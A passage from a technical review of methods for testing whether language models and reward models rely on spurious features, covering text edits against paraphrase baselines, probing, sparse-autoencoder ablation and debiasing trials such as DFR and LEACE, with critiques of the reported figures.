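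Removing several features at once is a larger problem than label errors on CivilComments. The fall of 49.4 points for sexual orientation terms includes comments from which GPT-4o also removed insults or racial terms. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore ran a stricter test on BERT, removing one feature at a time and keeping the others. Nine of the ten features passed, including sexual orientation terms, and interjections failed (p = 0.068). This is good evidence that BERT responds to the identity terms themselves, but the paper gives no effect sizes for the stricter test.

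Ravuru and Srivastava say that the change measured after joint removal is an upper limit on a feature's individual contribution. That is true only if the other removed features push the prediction in the same direction and the edit removes the cue. The "cannot" in the temple example and the remaining criticism in film reviews can make the measured change too small.

Whether an edit should hold other properties fixed depends on the purpose of the test. *LIBERTy* (2026) distinguishes confounders, which influence both the edited property and the text, from mediators, through which the edited property affects the text. Suppose an edit changes a job applicant's level of education. Age may influence both education and the rest of the application, so the edit should keep age fixed. Education also affects which jobs the applicant has held, so the work history should change if the aim is to measure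 education's total effect. A test for reliance on a single word should hold as much else fixed as possible.

### Comparing an edit with a harmless paraphrase

A model may also respond to the rewriting itself. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The similar rates suggest that almost any rewording would have had about the same effect, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender.

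One proposed test pairs every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. For each example, the researcher subtracts the paraphrase's effect from the targeted edit's effect, then tests whether the average difference is above zero. Matching the share matters because, for one medical question, the proportion of altered answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens to changing 60%.

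They then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than that of a matched paraphrase. All five involved colourful language, such as added exclamations, and the smaller of two Llama models. Sampling noise was not the main explanation for the other effects. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the model's normal variation between repeated answers, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

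The method can still detect real effects. When the researchers swapped gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. However, the study used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning would make the comparison too strict, so the method may miss some real effects.

UNMASK has no such control, though one would be especially useful because its original pairs come from the classifier's training data and its edited pairs are new to the classifier. Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training can leave BERT almost perfect on its training pairs but only about 82% accurate on new ones. Any rewrite might therefore lower the probability of the correct label, whatever feature it removed. BERT's ten average drops on MNLI are all at least 6.7 points, so a general loss of a few points could explain much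 of the smaller drops. RoBERTa's near-zero result suggests that this loss is small for RoBERTa on at least one set of edits, but no BERT result sets a similar limit.

UNMASK measures probabilities, which reveal more than changed answers do. Yang and colleagues swapped gender in biographies and asked a language model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its odds against "nurse") by about half a unit. But gender swaps changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did, because the model usually favored one answer strongly.

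Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, test whether a language model uses a feature by editing it and checking whether the model's answer changes. Their benchmark, ICE-Guard, gives models 3,000 short cases that require a decision, such as whether to interview an applicant or approve a loan. Each case has a second version with a different name, a more or less prestigious source, or a different framing of the same facts, such as a death rate in place of a survival rate. They measured a noise baseline of about 5% on 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym.

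Averaged over 11 models, changing names altered 2.2% of decisions, changing sources 5.8%, and changing the framing 5.0%. The name changes had less effect than the baseline, and the other two averages are too close to it to show a clear effect. Investment decisions changed more often, 22.6% of them after a change of source and 20.4% after a change of framing, and both confidence intervals lie well above 5%. However, reframing a fact changes more words than the controls do, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a fair baseline for framing would be higher.

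Basu and Chakraborty also describe a test that compares the targeted swap with random word substitutions. A case counts as a win if the targeted swap changes the decision more often than the random substitutions do on average, and they require wins in more than 55% of cases. A case can't be a win if the targeted swap leaves the decision unchanged, so the share of wins can't exceed the share of changed decisions. Even in the investment cases, too few decisions changed to meet the requirement.

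Their power calculation is also too optimistic. They say that 50 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 10%, but the chance is only 38%. A one-sided test at the 5% level against a 5% baseline needs at least 6 changed decisions out of 50, and a true rate of 10% often produces fewer.

### Rewrite tests of reward models

Similar tests can show which features affect a reward model's scores. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot to give answers people prefer. If the reward model gives high scores to long or confident answers regardless of their quality, the chatbot may become wordier or more confident without becoming more helpful.

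*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for unintended changes by rewriting each response twice. Suppose a feature adds *a* to the score, and any rewrite also fixes typos, which adds *b*. If the original has the feature and the first rewrite removes it, the difference between their scores is *a* − *b*. The second rewrite restores the feature. Both rewrites have their typos fixed, so the difference between their scores is *a*.

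They tested this on film reviews, adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should have almost no effect on the reward. One such review originally scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would therefore suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the initial vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly implies no effect. Across the dataset, the bias of the single-rewrite estimate grew with the number of typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

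The correction is exact on average if the unintended changes do not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and their effect on the score does not depend on the feature either. The first assumption is doubtful for some edits. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had a language model rate the quality of direct rewrites from 1 to 10. Rewrites that added an attribute scored 9.38 on average, and those that removed one scored 7.97. A more guided procedure raised the score for removal to 9.32. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to recognise attributes such as length and confidence, with a separate term for changes that all the rewrites share, so that the model does not attribute those changes to length or confidence.

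UNMASK compares originals with single rewrites. It could apply the double-rewrite method by asking GPT-4o to put the feature back into each edited pair, so that both versions would also be new to the classifier. Reber and colleagues also point out that removing an attribute from examples that have it can have a different effect from adding it to examples that lack it. UNMASK tests only removal, but for sentiment, adding could be more revealing. If mentioning "a terrible storm" in the plot summary of a favourable review lowered the predicted sentiment, that would show that the model uses "terrible" even where the word doesn't describe the film's quality.

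The choice of method changes the conclusions about real reward models. In most cases, Reber and colleagues found a much larger effect of length when they compared the average scores of long and short responses than when they used double rewriting. They suggest that some of the reported preference for long answers comes from other differences between long and short responses.

Rewrite tests also need a rule for examples where no edit succeeds. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects a rewritten response if it shares too few words with the original or, for some kinds of task, changes the numbers. If no valid rewrite remains, the method records a sensitivity of zero and gives the example full weight in training. This is cautious for training, but it treats an untested example as if the feature had no effect on the model.

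None of these measurements shows whether a preference is a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore added human judgements to the double-rewrite method. The researchers produced pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs.

The reward models preferred structured responses, such as lists, 89.5% of the time. People mostly preferred them too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models and the majority disagreed on more than half. Testing only whether the models use a feature would make structure look like the most serious problem, even though models and people agreed most on structure.

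Ranking features by their association with annotators' choices in the training data would have been similarly misleading. When only one of two responses was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. Structure would have ranked above jargon, but jargon was the feature the models misused.

### Challenge sets

A challenge set such as HANS keeps word overlap and changes the correct label, rather than removing the overlap. To change the label, however, the designers have to change something else, and the model may fail because of that other change.

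Joshi and colleagues checked this by comparing HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. The table shows the accuracy of two models trained on MNLI.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, not entailment | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, not entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

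RoBERTa was 43.7 points more accurate on entailments than on other pairs in HANS, but only 3.5 points more accurate in MNLI. A model that relied on overlap alone would have failed on both sets. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to constructions that a model must handle to do well on HANS but that rarely appear in MNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers" or a sentence that begins with "Probably". A model that has not learned how these constructions change the meaning may rely on overlap instead, or may misread the sentence.

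The MNLI pairs may make the models look better than they are. Crowd workers often wrote contradictions by keeping most of the premise's words and adding a "not". A model could label many of these pairs correctly by using word overlap to predict entailment unless it finds a negation. Many HANS pairs lack this clue, so they can expose a reliance on overlap that the MNLI pairs hide.

Edits help to decide between these readings because they change the overlap in familiar kinds of sentences. In UNMASK's tests, reducing overlap lowered the probability of entailment for both BERT and the smaller version of RoBERTa, which supports the view that overlap influences them even on MNLI-style text. BERT's probability fell by an average of 11 to 15 points, depending on how the pipeline defined overlap. That is much less than its near-total failure on HANS would suggest, but HANS measures how often a model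 answers wrongly when overlap is misleading, while the edits measure how much confidence it loses when overlap is reduced.

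## Probes and interventions inside the model

Researchers can study the model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from the text to make a prediction, instead of editing the text itself. They can then remove a feature from the representation without writing a natural sentence that lacks it. However, a representation, like a dataset, can contain information about a feature that the model never uses.

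### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a feature from a model's representation. To build one for tense, a researcher freezes the model, runs sentences through it and trains the probe to predict each sentence's tense from its representation. If the probe does much better than guessing on new sentences, the representation contains something correlated with tense, which the rest of the model may or may not use.

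Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, probed for tense in models trained on data where tense could not help predict the label. The data were about 70,000 MNLI pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples of ordinary MNLI pairs. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular, then with pairs whose objects were all singular. The table gives probe accuracy for one of their four model designs; guessing would score 50%.

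| Feature | Model trained on ordinary pairs | Model trained on pairs where the feature never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all four designs, the largest drop was 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When the same design started from random embeddings, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%.

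The selection was imperfect because the automatic rules for identifying tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoided this problem. Its inputs were strings of "a" and "b", and a premise entailed a hypothesis if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the label, but probes could still detect it well above chance.

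A probe can therefore read a feature that did not help in training. The trained models may still be sensitive to that feature, since a model trained only on the past tense might respond differently to the present tense.

A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If a probe can't find a feature, later layers may not be able to either, provided the probe is as capable as they are. A linear probe, which computes only a weighted sum, would miss an exclusive-or pattern that later layers could extract.

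### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned probing into a causal test. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions in the representation that it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always giving the most common answer. Then they passed the altered representation to the rest of the model and measured the change in its predictions. For a representation h and a direction w of length 1, removal means

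h′ = h − (h · w)w,

which leaves nothing of h along w.

They applied this to BERT's last layer and tested BERT on its original task of predicting words. In this version of the task, BERT could see the words it was predicting, so its accuracy was about 94% before anything was removed. They also removed the same number of random directions to check whether any removal would do similar damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
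|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, which is good evidence that the last step of word prediction uses part of speech.

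Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the evidence is much weaker. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation, and removing the same number at random accounts for 82 of the 87 points lost. In a second experiment, where BERT had to predict hidden words, the procedure removed everything, and the targeted and random versions both scored 4.7%.

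That experiment also showed that BERT relies on part of speech more for some words than others. Removing this information lowered accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT then often predicted nouns and verbs in place of grammatical words, in one case "rotate" instead of "and".

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) retested amnesic probing in three cases. In two of them, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so by Elazar and colleagues' standard there was no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE, which remove information more precisely. The next section covers erasure as a debiasing method and a proof that probe-guided removal can fail.

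A lack of damage after removing a property can mislead too, because later layers may rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only about 6 to 13 points. Later layers can recover the property because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can read. A model may also hold two copies of the same information, and then removing only one would change nothing.

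### Sparse autoencoders and the SHIFT procedure

A probe can look only for a feature that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a model's activations (the numbers in its representation) into many candidates without being told what to look for. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as

f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant + error,

where each v is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of that direction for the current input. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. Many papers call these components "features", but they are parts of the model rather than properties of the input, so they are called latents here. People interpret a latent by reading the text that activates it most strongly and the words that it makes more likely.

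*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) chooses latents by their effect on the model's output. Suppose the input to a language model is "The teacher". The researchers set one latent to the value it would have had for "The teachers", keep the input the same, and measure how much the model's preference shifts from "is" to "are". For a classifier, they set the latent to zero instead.

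Running the model once for each latent would be slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient by the change in the latent, but it can be badly wrong when the model is confident. In the earlier logistic regression example, the gradient was only 0.0025 at a score of 6. If one latent contributes that whole score, setting it to zero lowers the probability by about 50 percentage points, but the simple estimate is 1.5. They use gradients at ten intermediate values of the latent, which would give an estimate of about 57 percentage points here.

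They used this in a debiasing procedure called SHIFT. Their data were short professional biographies, and the training set contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession therefore predicted the label equally well, and no count of labels could show which to remove. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and proceeded as follows:

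1. They estimated each latent's effect on the classifier and kept the 67 with large effects.
2. They interpreted each one by hand and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as latents that promote female-associated language.
3. They set those 55 to zero.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time.

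| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

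SHIFT uses estimated effects to identify what the classifier relies on, and human judgements to identify what the task depends on. The effects alone would not have been enough, since the 12 latents that the researchers kept also had large effects.

The method in the fourth row was supposed to be hard to match, because it used balanced data to find the latents that contributed most to predicting gender. Selecting latents by human judgement did equally well on average and 13 points better on the worst group. Marks and colleagues could not select individual neurons this way because they found almost none of them interpretable.

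They present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended features that nobody has identified in advance, but they built this experiment around gender, so it does not test whether a reviewer would recognise an unexpected feature. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and a reviewer would not see a feature in that part.

Setting activations to zero may also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, causing it to fail for reasons unrelated to the feature. This risk is smaller for latents, which are already zero on most inputs, than for neurons, which Marks and colleagues set to their average values instead. Even zeroing latents can create an unusual state, such as when the model reads a biography full of "she" with every female-related latent set to zero.

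### Choosing latents by activation or by effect

Researchers often choose latents by the text that activates them, which has the same weakness as sufficiency screening. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compared this method with choosing latents by their effect. Steering means strengthening a latent so that a model writes more about some concept.

A latent's input and output scores both use a list of the 20 words or word parts that its direction favours most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how likely the model is to continue "In my experience," with a word on the list when the latent is strengthened.

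One latent in Gemma 2, an open-weight model, responded to "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strengthening it moderately had no useful effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school". Another latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it produced fluent text about a girl's hair. Among 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few scored highly on both measures. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late layers.

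Arad and colleagues then used 1,000 latents from AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores text from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its fluency and how well it follows instructions. Dropping latents with output scores below 0.1 raised the average benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. These are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold increases. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to lower scores published earlier. The filtered averages leave out the concepts whose latents failed the test. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

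Later work supports choosing features by their effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that steering with the latents most correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to produce it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) combines a screen with a causal test. It keeps the 300 latents that activate more often on task prompts than on neutral ones, fixes each at a set strength, and discards those that barely change the output.

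For debiasing, however, the effect that matters is from removing a latent, not strengthening it. A latent that makes a model write about hair when strengthened may be inactive on every input where the model makes a biased prediction. Choosing latents for removal therefore requires ablating (removing) them on the inputs of interest.

### When a feature is spread across latents

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. They train one probe on biased data and another to predict the spurious feature, such as gender. They set to zero the latents that contribute most to the second probe and measure how far the first one recovers:

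score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before).

A score of 1 means that ablation recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The test measures how well a few latents isolate the feature, not whether the language model itself uses it, because the biased classifier is a probe the researchers added.

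Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and mostly reported results for ablating 20 latents. With most designs, scores fell as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They attribute this to larger autoencoders splitting concepts into narrower parts. One latent for "female" might become separate latents for "she", women's names and "mother", so removing some leaves the others. Scores also fell when they ablated other numbers of latents, so the cause was not just that 20 is a smaller share of a larger total.

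A latent can also miss some instances of the feature it detects. For example, a latent for words beginning with "S" might miss 5% of them because other latents activate on those words instead. Ablating it would leave the feature intact in those cases.

The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow latents together, generally improved with size on Gemma 2 but had no such advantage on a smaller model. The ranking of designs is uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that the test uses only two datasets, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) considers current benchmarks based on language models too noisy to distinguish improvements in design.

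### Graffiti on freight cars

The same approach works on images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and processes them together. The researchers traced which latents in each layer contributed to a prediction. For a photograph of a freight car, the final "freight car" latent depended on earlier latents for wheels, containers and graffiti. Graffiti is a spurious cue because it is common on freight cars in the training images but is not part of what makes something a freight car.

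The researchers examined seven classes with known spurious features, using one image from each to find a spurious latent. They then ablated that latent and tested whether the model could distinguish images of the real object from images with only the spurious feature. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen image of the object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. A method that analyses all the training images in each class reached an AUC of 0.917, so ablating one latent per class, found from a single image, achieved about four-fifths of that method's gain.

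The higher AUC is causal evidence that the model had relied on these features. It doesn't show how well the method would find spurious features in classes where nobody had already reported them. Interpreting each latent also depends on human judgement.

### Shortcut or interference?

A model's representation of a spurious feature might help or hinder it on some examples. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, propose a measurement relevant to this. In one experiment, a classifier predicts whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and the spurious feature is whether the person is male. They subtract the average representation of women from that of men to get a direction, remove that direction, and record the change in accuracy for each group. A drop means the direction was helping that group, while a rise means it was interfering.

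Deng and colleagues publish only the absolute difference between the two groups' drops in accuracy. If removal lowers men's accuracy by 30 points and women's by 10, the difference is 20. It is also 20 if removal raises men's accuracy by 30 points and women's by 10. One trained model had a difference of 55.5 points, but what was removed could have been either helping or interfering. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish between the two.

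Even if the sign were known, a problem would remain, because the direction can encode hair colour as well as gender. Suppose 20% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, and the representation encodes hair colour but not gender. The averages for men and women would still differ, and the direction between them would be the direction for hair colour. Removing it would destroy the information needed for the label. Comparing men and women with the same hair colour would avoid this error.

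*BiasFlow* provides better evidence on the difference between information a probe can read and information the model uses. A model trained with GroupDRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of optimising for the worst group, had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%, yet a probe could identify men with 92.5% accuracy. Deng and colleagues then trained a new final layer on the original biased data, keeping the other layers frozen. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% they got when they did this to a model trained in the standard way. A successful probe can therefore reveal information that a later classifier might exploit, even if the current one does well without it.

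They also added a training penalty that pulls together the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. With the penalty, the GroupDRO model scored 64.1% on the worst group after the same retraining, and probe accuracy for "male" fell to 72.2%. But the penalty also removed information about correlated features. Probe accuracy fell from 88.4% to 67.8% for lipstick and from 85.5% to 70.2% for heavy make-up. Accuracy for narrow eyes barely changed, at about 85%, but this is probably close to the share of people without narrow eyes, so there may have been little information to remove.

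Losing information about lipstick could matter for other tasks even if it doesn't matter for recognising blond hair. When Deng and colleagues reused the representations to detect smiling, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy for three of the six training methods they tested and lowered it for the other three.

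## Debiasing trials with well-chosen and badly chosen features

If a model does not use a feature, debiasing against that feature changes the model without correcting any reliance. Whether the change is harmful depends on the method and on what else the model stores alongside the feature.

### What each method does with a feature

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes a trained model except for its last layer, which predicts the label from weighted sums of the numbers in the representation. It retrains that layer on data in which a chosen feature does not predict the label. Relying on the feature no longer reduces the model's errors, so the feature's weight should shrink. For each MNLI feature, Ravuru and Srivastava sort training pairs into six groups (three labels, with and without the feature) and cut every group to the size of the smallest. They then pool the data for all the features,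 which may undo some of the balance because pairs chosen to balance one feature may not be balanced for another.

Product of experts trains the main model alongside a weak model that sees only the suspect features. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the products to add up to 1, and adjusts the main model to improve this combined prediction. After training, the main model makes predictions without the weak model.

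Suppose there are two labels and a feature points to the correct one in 90% of examples. The weak model gives 90% probability to the label the feature points to, and the main model starts at 50% for each label. The combined probability of the correct label is 90% when the feature is right and 10% when it is wrong. As in the earlier logistic regression example, the gradient is one minus this probability. Nine examples in ten therefore push the main model towards the feature with a strength of 0.1, and the tenth pushes it away with a strength of 0.9. These pushes cancel, so training does not move the main model towards the feature.

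Linear erasure changes the representation so that a linear probe cannot detect the feature. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Elazar and colleagues used, trains a probe, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats. LEACE takes one step and does not train a probe. It computes the difference between the average representations of examples with and without the feature, then subtracts some multiple of that difference from each example's representation. It chooses the multiples to make the two averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible.

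The table shows what each method should do in principle.

| Method | The model does not use the feature | The model uses it, but it is irrelevant to the label | The label depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Little change, apart from noise due to the smaller training set | The last layer relies on it less | Reliance on the feature alone weakens, but combinations such as "not good" can still guide the prediction |
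| Product of experts | Training shifts towards examples where the feature misleads, with no reliance to correct | The main model relies on it less | The main model may give it too little weight when working alone |
| Linear erasure | No change if the model stores the feature separately from the information it uses; otherwise, damage | Reliance falls, with the same risk of damage | Accuracy falls because the model loses information it needs |

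### Erasing sentiment words that failed verification

Ravuru and Srivastava tested debiasing without causal verification. They used eight IMDB features, each a group of sentiment words such as "terrible" or "excellent". All eight had passed the statistical screens but failed the edit test, perhaps because the edited reviews still contained plenty of other evidence of sentiment. They debiased BERT on these features anyway, then evaluated it on IMDB and three other datasets.

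| Test data | Standard training | DFR | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.07% | 91.85% | 72.22% |
| SST-2 | 87.84% | 88.99% | 84.17% |
| Yelp reviews | 91.41% | 90.66% | 79.94% |
| Tweets | 78.95% | 75.28% | 62.75% |

DFR barely changed accuracy on IMDB and had mixed results elsewhere. On SST-2, it classified ten more of the 872 sentences correctly. Product of experts also left IMDB accuracy almost unchanged, at 92.04%. All the figures come from one training run of one model, so the small differences could be noise. LEACE's 20-point drop is less likely to be noise, but a single run can't show how typical it is.

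Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that debiasing on features that fail verification does not help, but their trial supports this only weakly. No sentiment feature passed verification, so the trial had no verified features for comparison. It also did not measure accuracy on reviews where a sentiment word is misleading, which is where debiasing would be most likely to help.

LEACE and the edit test gave different results because they remove different things. Editing the words out of reviews changed BERT's predictions by less than a point on average, while erasing information about the same words with LEACE lowered accuracy by 20 points. Taking a word out of a review removes one clue but leaves the review's opinion in place. LEACE removes whatever distinguishes the representations of reviews with the word from those of reviews without it, and much of that difference is the opinion itself.

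One of the eight features is the presence of "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible", and 84% of the reviews with this feature are negative. Suppose a representation were a single number, +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and recorded nothing about individual words. The number would average −0.68 for reviews with one of these words and about +0.11 for the others. Linear erasure could make the averages equal only by giving every review the same number, which would destroy all the information about sentiment. But deleting "terrible" from a review that stayed negative would not change the number.

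BERT's representation has 768 numbers and can record words as well as sentiment, so erasure need not remove everything. At 72% accuracy, the model kept about half its advantage over guessing. LEACE needs to remove at most one direction per feature, so removing eight directions was enough to cause this loss. Erasing a feature can therefore do harm even if an edit test showed no effect.

### Dropping one unverified feature

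CivilComments is a more direct test of whether verification improves debiasing. All ten of UNMASK's features passed the edit test when removed jointly, but interjections failed the stricter test on BERT, in which features were removed one at a time. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore debiased once with all ten features and once with the nine that passed both tests. The table shows worst-group accuracy over 16 groups (eight identities, each split into toxic and non-toxic), with the standard deviation across three training runs.

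| Method | BERT, ten features | BERT, nine features | RoBERTa, ten features | RoBERTa, nine features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 70.67% ± 2.79 | 71.84% ± 1.94 | 72.12% ± 0.26 | 71.91% ± 0.62 |
| Product of experts | 66.03% ± 1.26 | 65.96% ± 0.99 | 64.88% ± 1.58 | 64.41% ± 1.44 |
| LEACE | 65.53% ± 1.46 | 65.41% ± 0.93 | 64.55% ± 0.89 | 63.97% ± 1.64 |

The 1.17-point gain for DFR on BERT could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 2 points with three runs of each version. Ravuru and Srivastava instead attribute the gain to leaving out a feature that only adds noise. They tested six methods on each model, and dropping interjections lowered the average score in 10 of the 12 comparisons, always by less than a point.

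The test was also weak because it changed only one feature out of ten, and that feature may well affect the model, since its p-value in the stricter test was 0.068. The nine-feature list was verified only on BERT, so the RoBERTa results come from debiasing one model with a list verified on another. A stronger trial would compare two lists of equal length, one of features the model uses and one of features that precise tests had shown to have almost no effect.

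Standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.97% on BERT and 55.66% on RoBERTa, and DFR raised it by 12 to 16 points with either list. DFR's BERT scores are close to the 70.1% that an earlier study obtained using hand-labelled groups. UNMASK's features clearly help DFR on this dataset, but the trial does not show that the final verification step made them more useful.

### When a plain word list does better

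Ravuru and Srivastava also replaced UNMASK's features with the ten words that had the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI), all of them insults. With DFR on BERT, the words gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.80% (± 6.91), against 71.84% for UNMASK's nine features. With product of experts, the words did better than UNMASK's features, at 69.34% against 65.96%. The standard deviations for product of experts were only about a point, so noise is a less convincing explanation for that difference.

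Compared with the average of three simpler ways of choosing features, including the PMI list, product of experts with UNMASK's features wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic comments that mention an identity, such as being gay, but missed more toxic ones. This was true for all eight identity groups. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that using UNMASK's features suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more strongly.

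Average accuracy across the 16 groups was 77.64% with UNMASK's features, 78.07% with the insults and 77.67% with standard training. Product of experts therefore mostly moved errors from some groups to others, and worst-group accuracy depended on which groups gained errors.

Insults may help because a weak model that sees only insults already gets the most obvious toxic comments right, so the main model learns more from toxic comments without insults. That could improve its detection of subtler abuse, including abuse aimed at the groups in the benchmark, even though the list contains no identity terms. A better worst-group score therefore does not show that the method corrected the model's reliance on the chosen features.

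Results on MNLI were similar. On the HANS pairs where the hypothesis reorders the premise's words and is not entailed, BERT scored 9.5% after standard training and 54.3% after product of experts with UNMASK's features, three of which measure word overlap. The PMI words gave about two-thirds of that improvement, for a score of 40.1%, even though a list of single words cannot measure overlap between two sentences. This comparison is rough, because Ravuru and Srivastava ran the word list with only one random seed, and UNMASK's three runs ranged from 37.4% to 74.7%.

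### Less reliance, lower accuracy

A debiasing method can also reduce a model's measured reliance on well-chosen features and still make the model worse. Ravuru and Srivastava debiased BERT on the nine verified MNLI features, then repeated their edit test. The table shows how much the average change in probability shrank, and the worst-group accuracy for groups defined by label and negation.

| Training | Reduction in measured reliance | Worst-group accuracy |
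|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 62.07% ± 4.14 |
| DFR, last layer only | 62.3% ± 6.3 | 37.93% ± 8.05 |
| DFR, whole model | 61.9% ± 5.9 | 68.58% ± 2.89 |
| Product of experts | 51.7% ± 22.8 | 71.26% ± 2.30 |

The two versions of DFR reduced reliance by almost the same amount, but one lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 points and the other raised it by more than 6. The worst group is 87 neutral pairs with a negation word. Models with standard training classified an average of 54 correctly, and retraining the last layer reduced this to 33.

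The edit test measures how far a prediction moves, not whether it is correct. A model that gave every pair the same probabilities would show a 100% reduction in reliance without having learned anything about the task. A model that became less confident overall would also appear to rely less on every feature. Measured reliance is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

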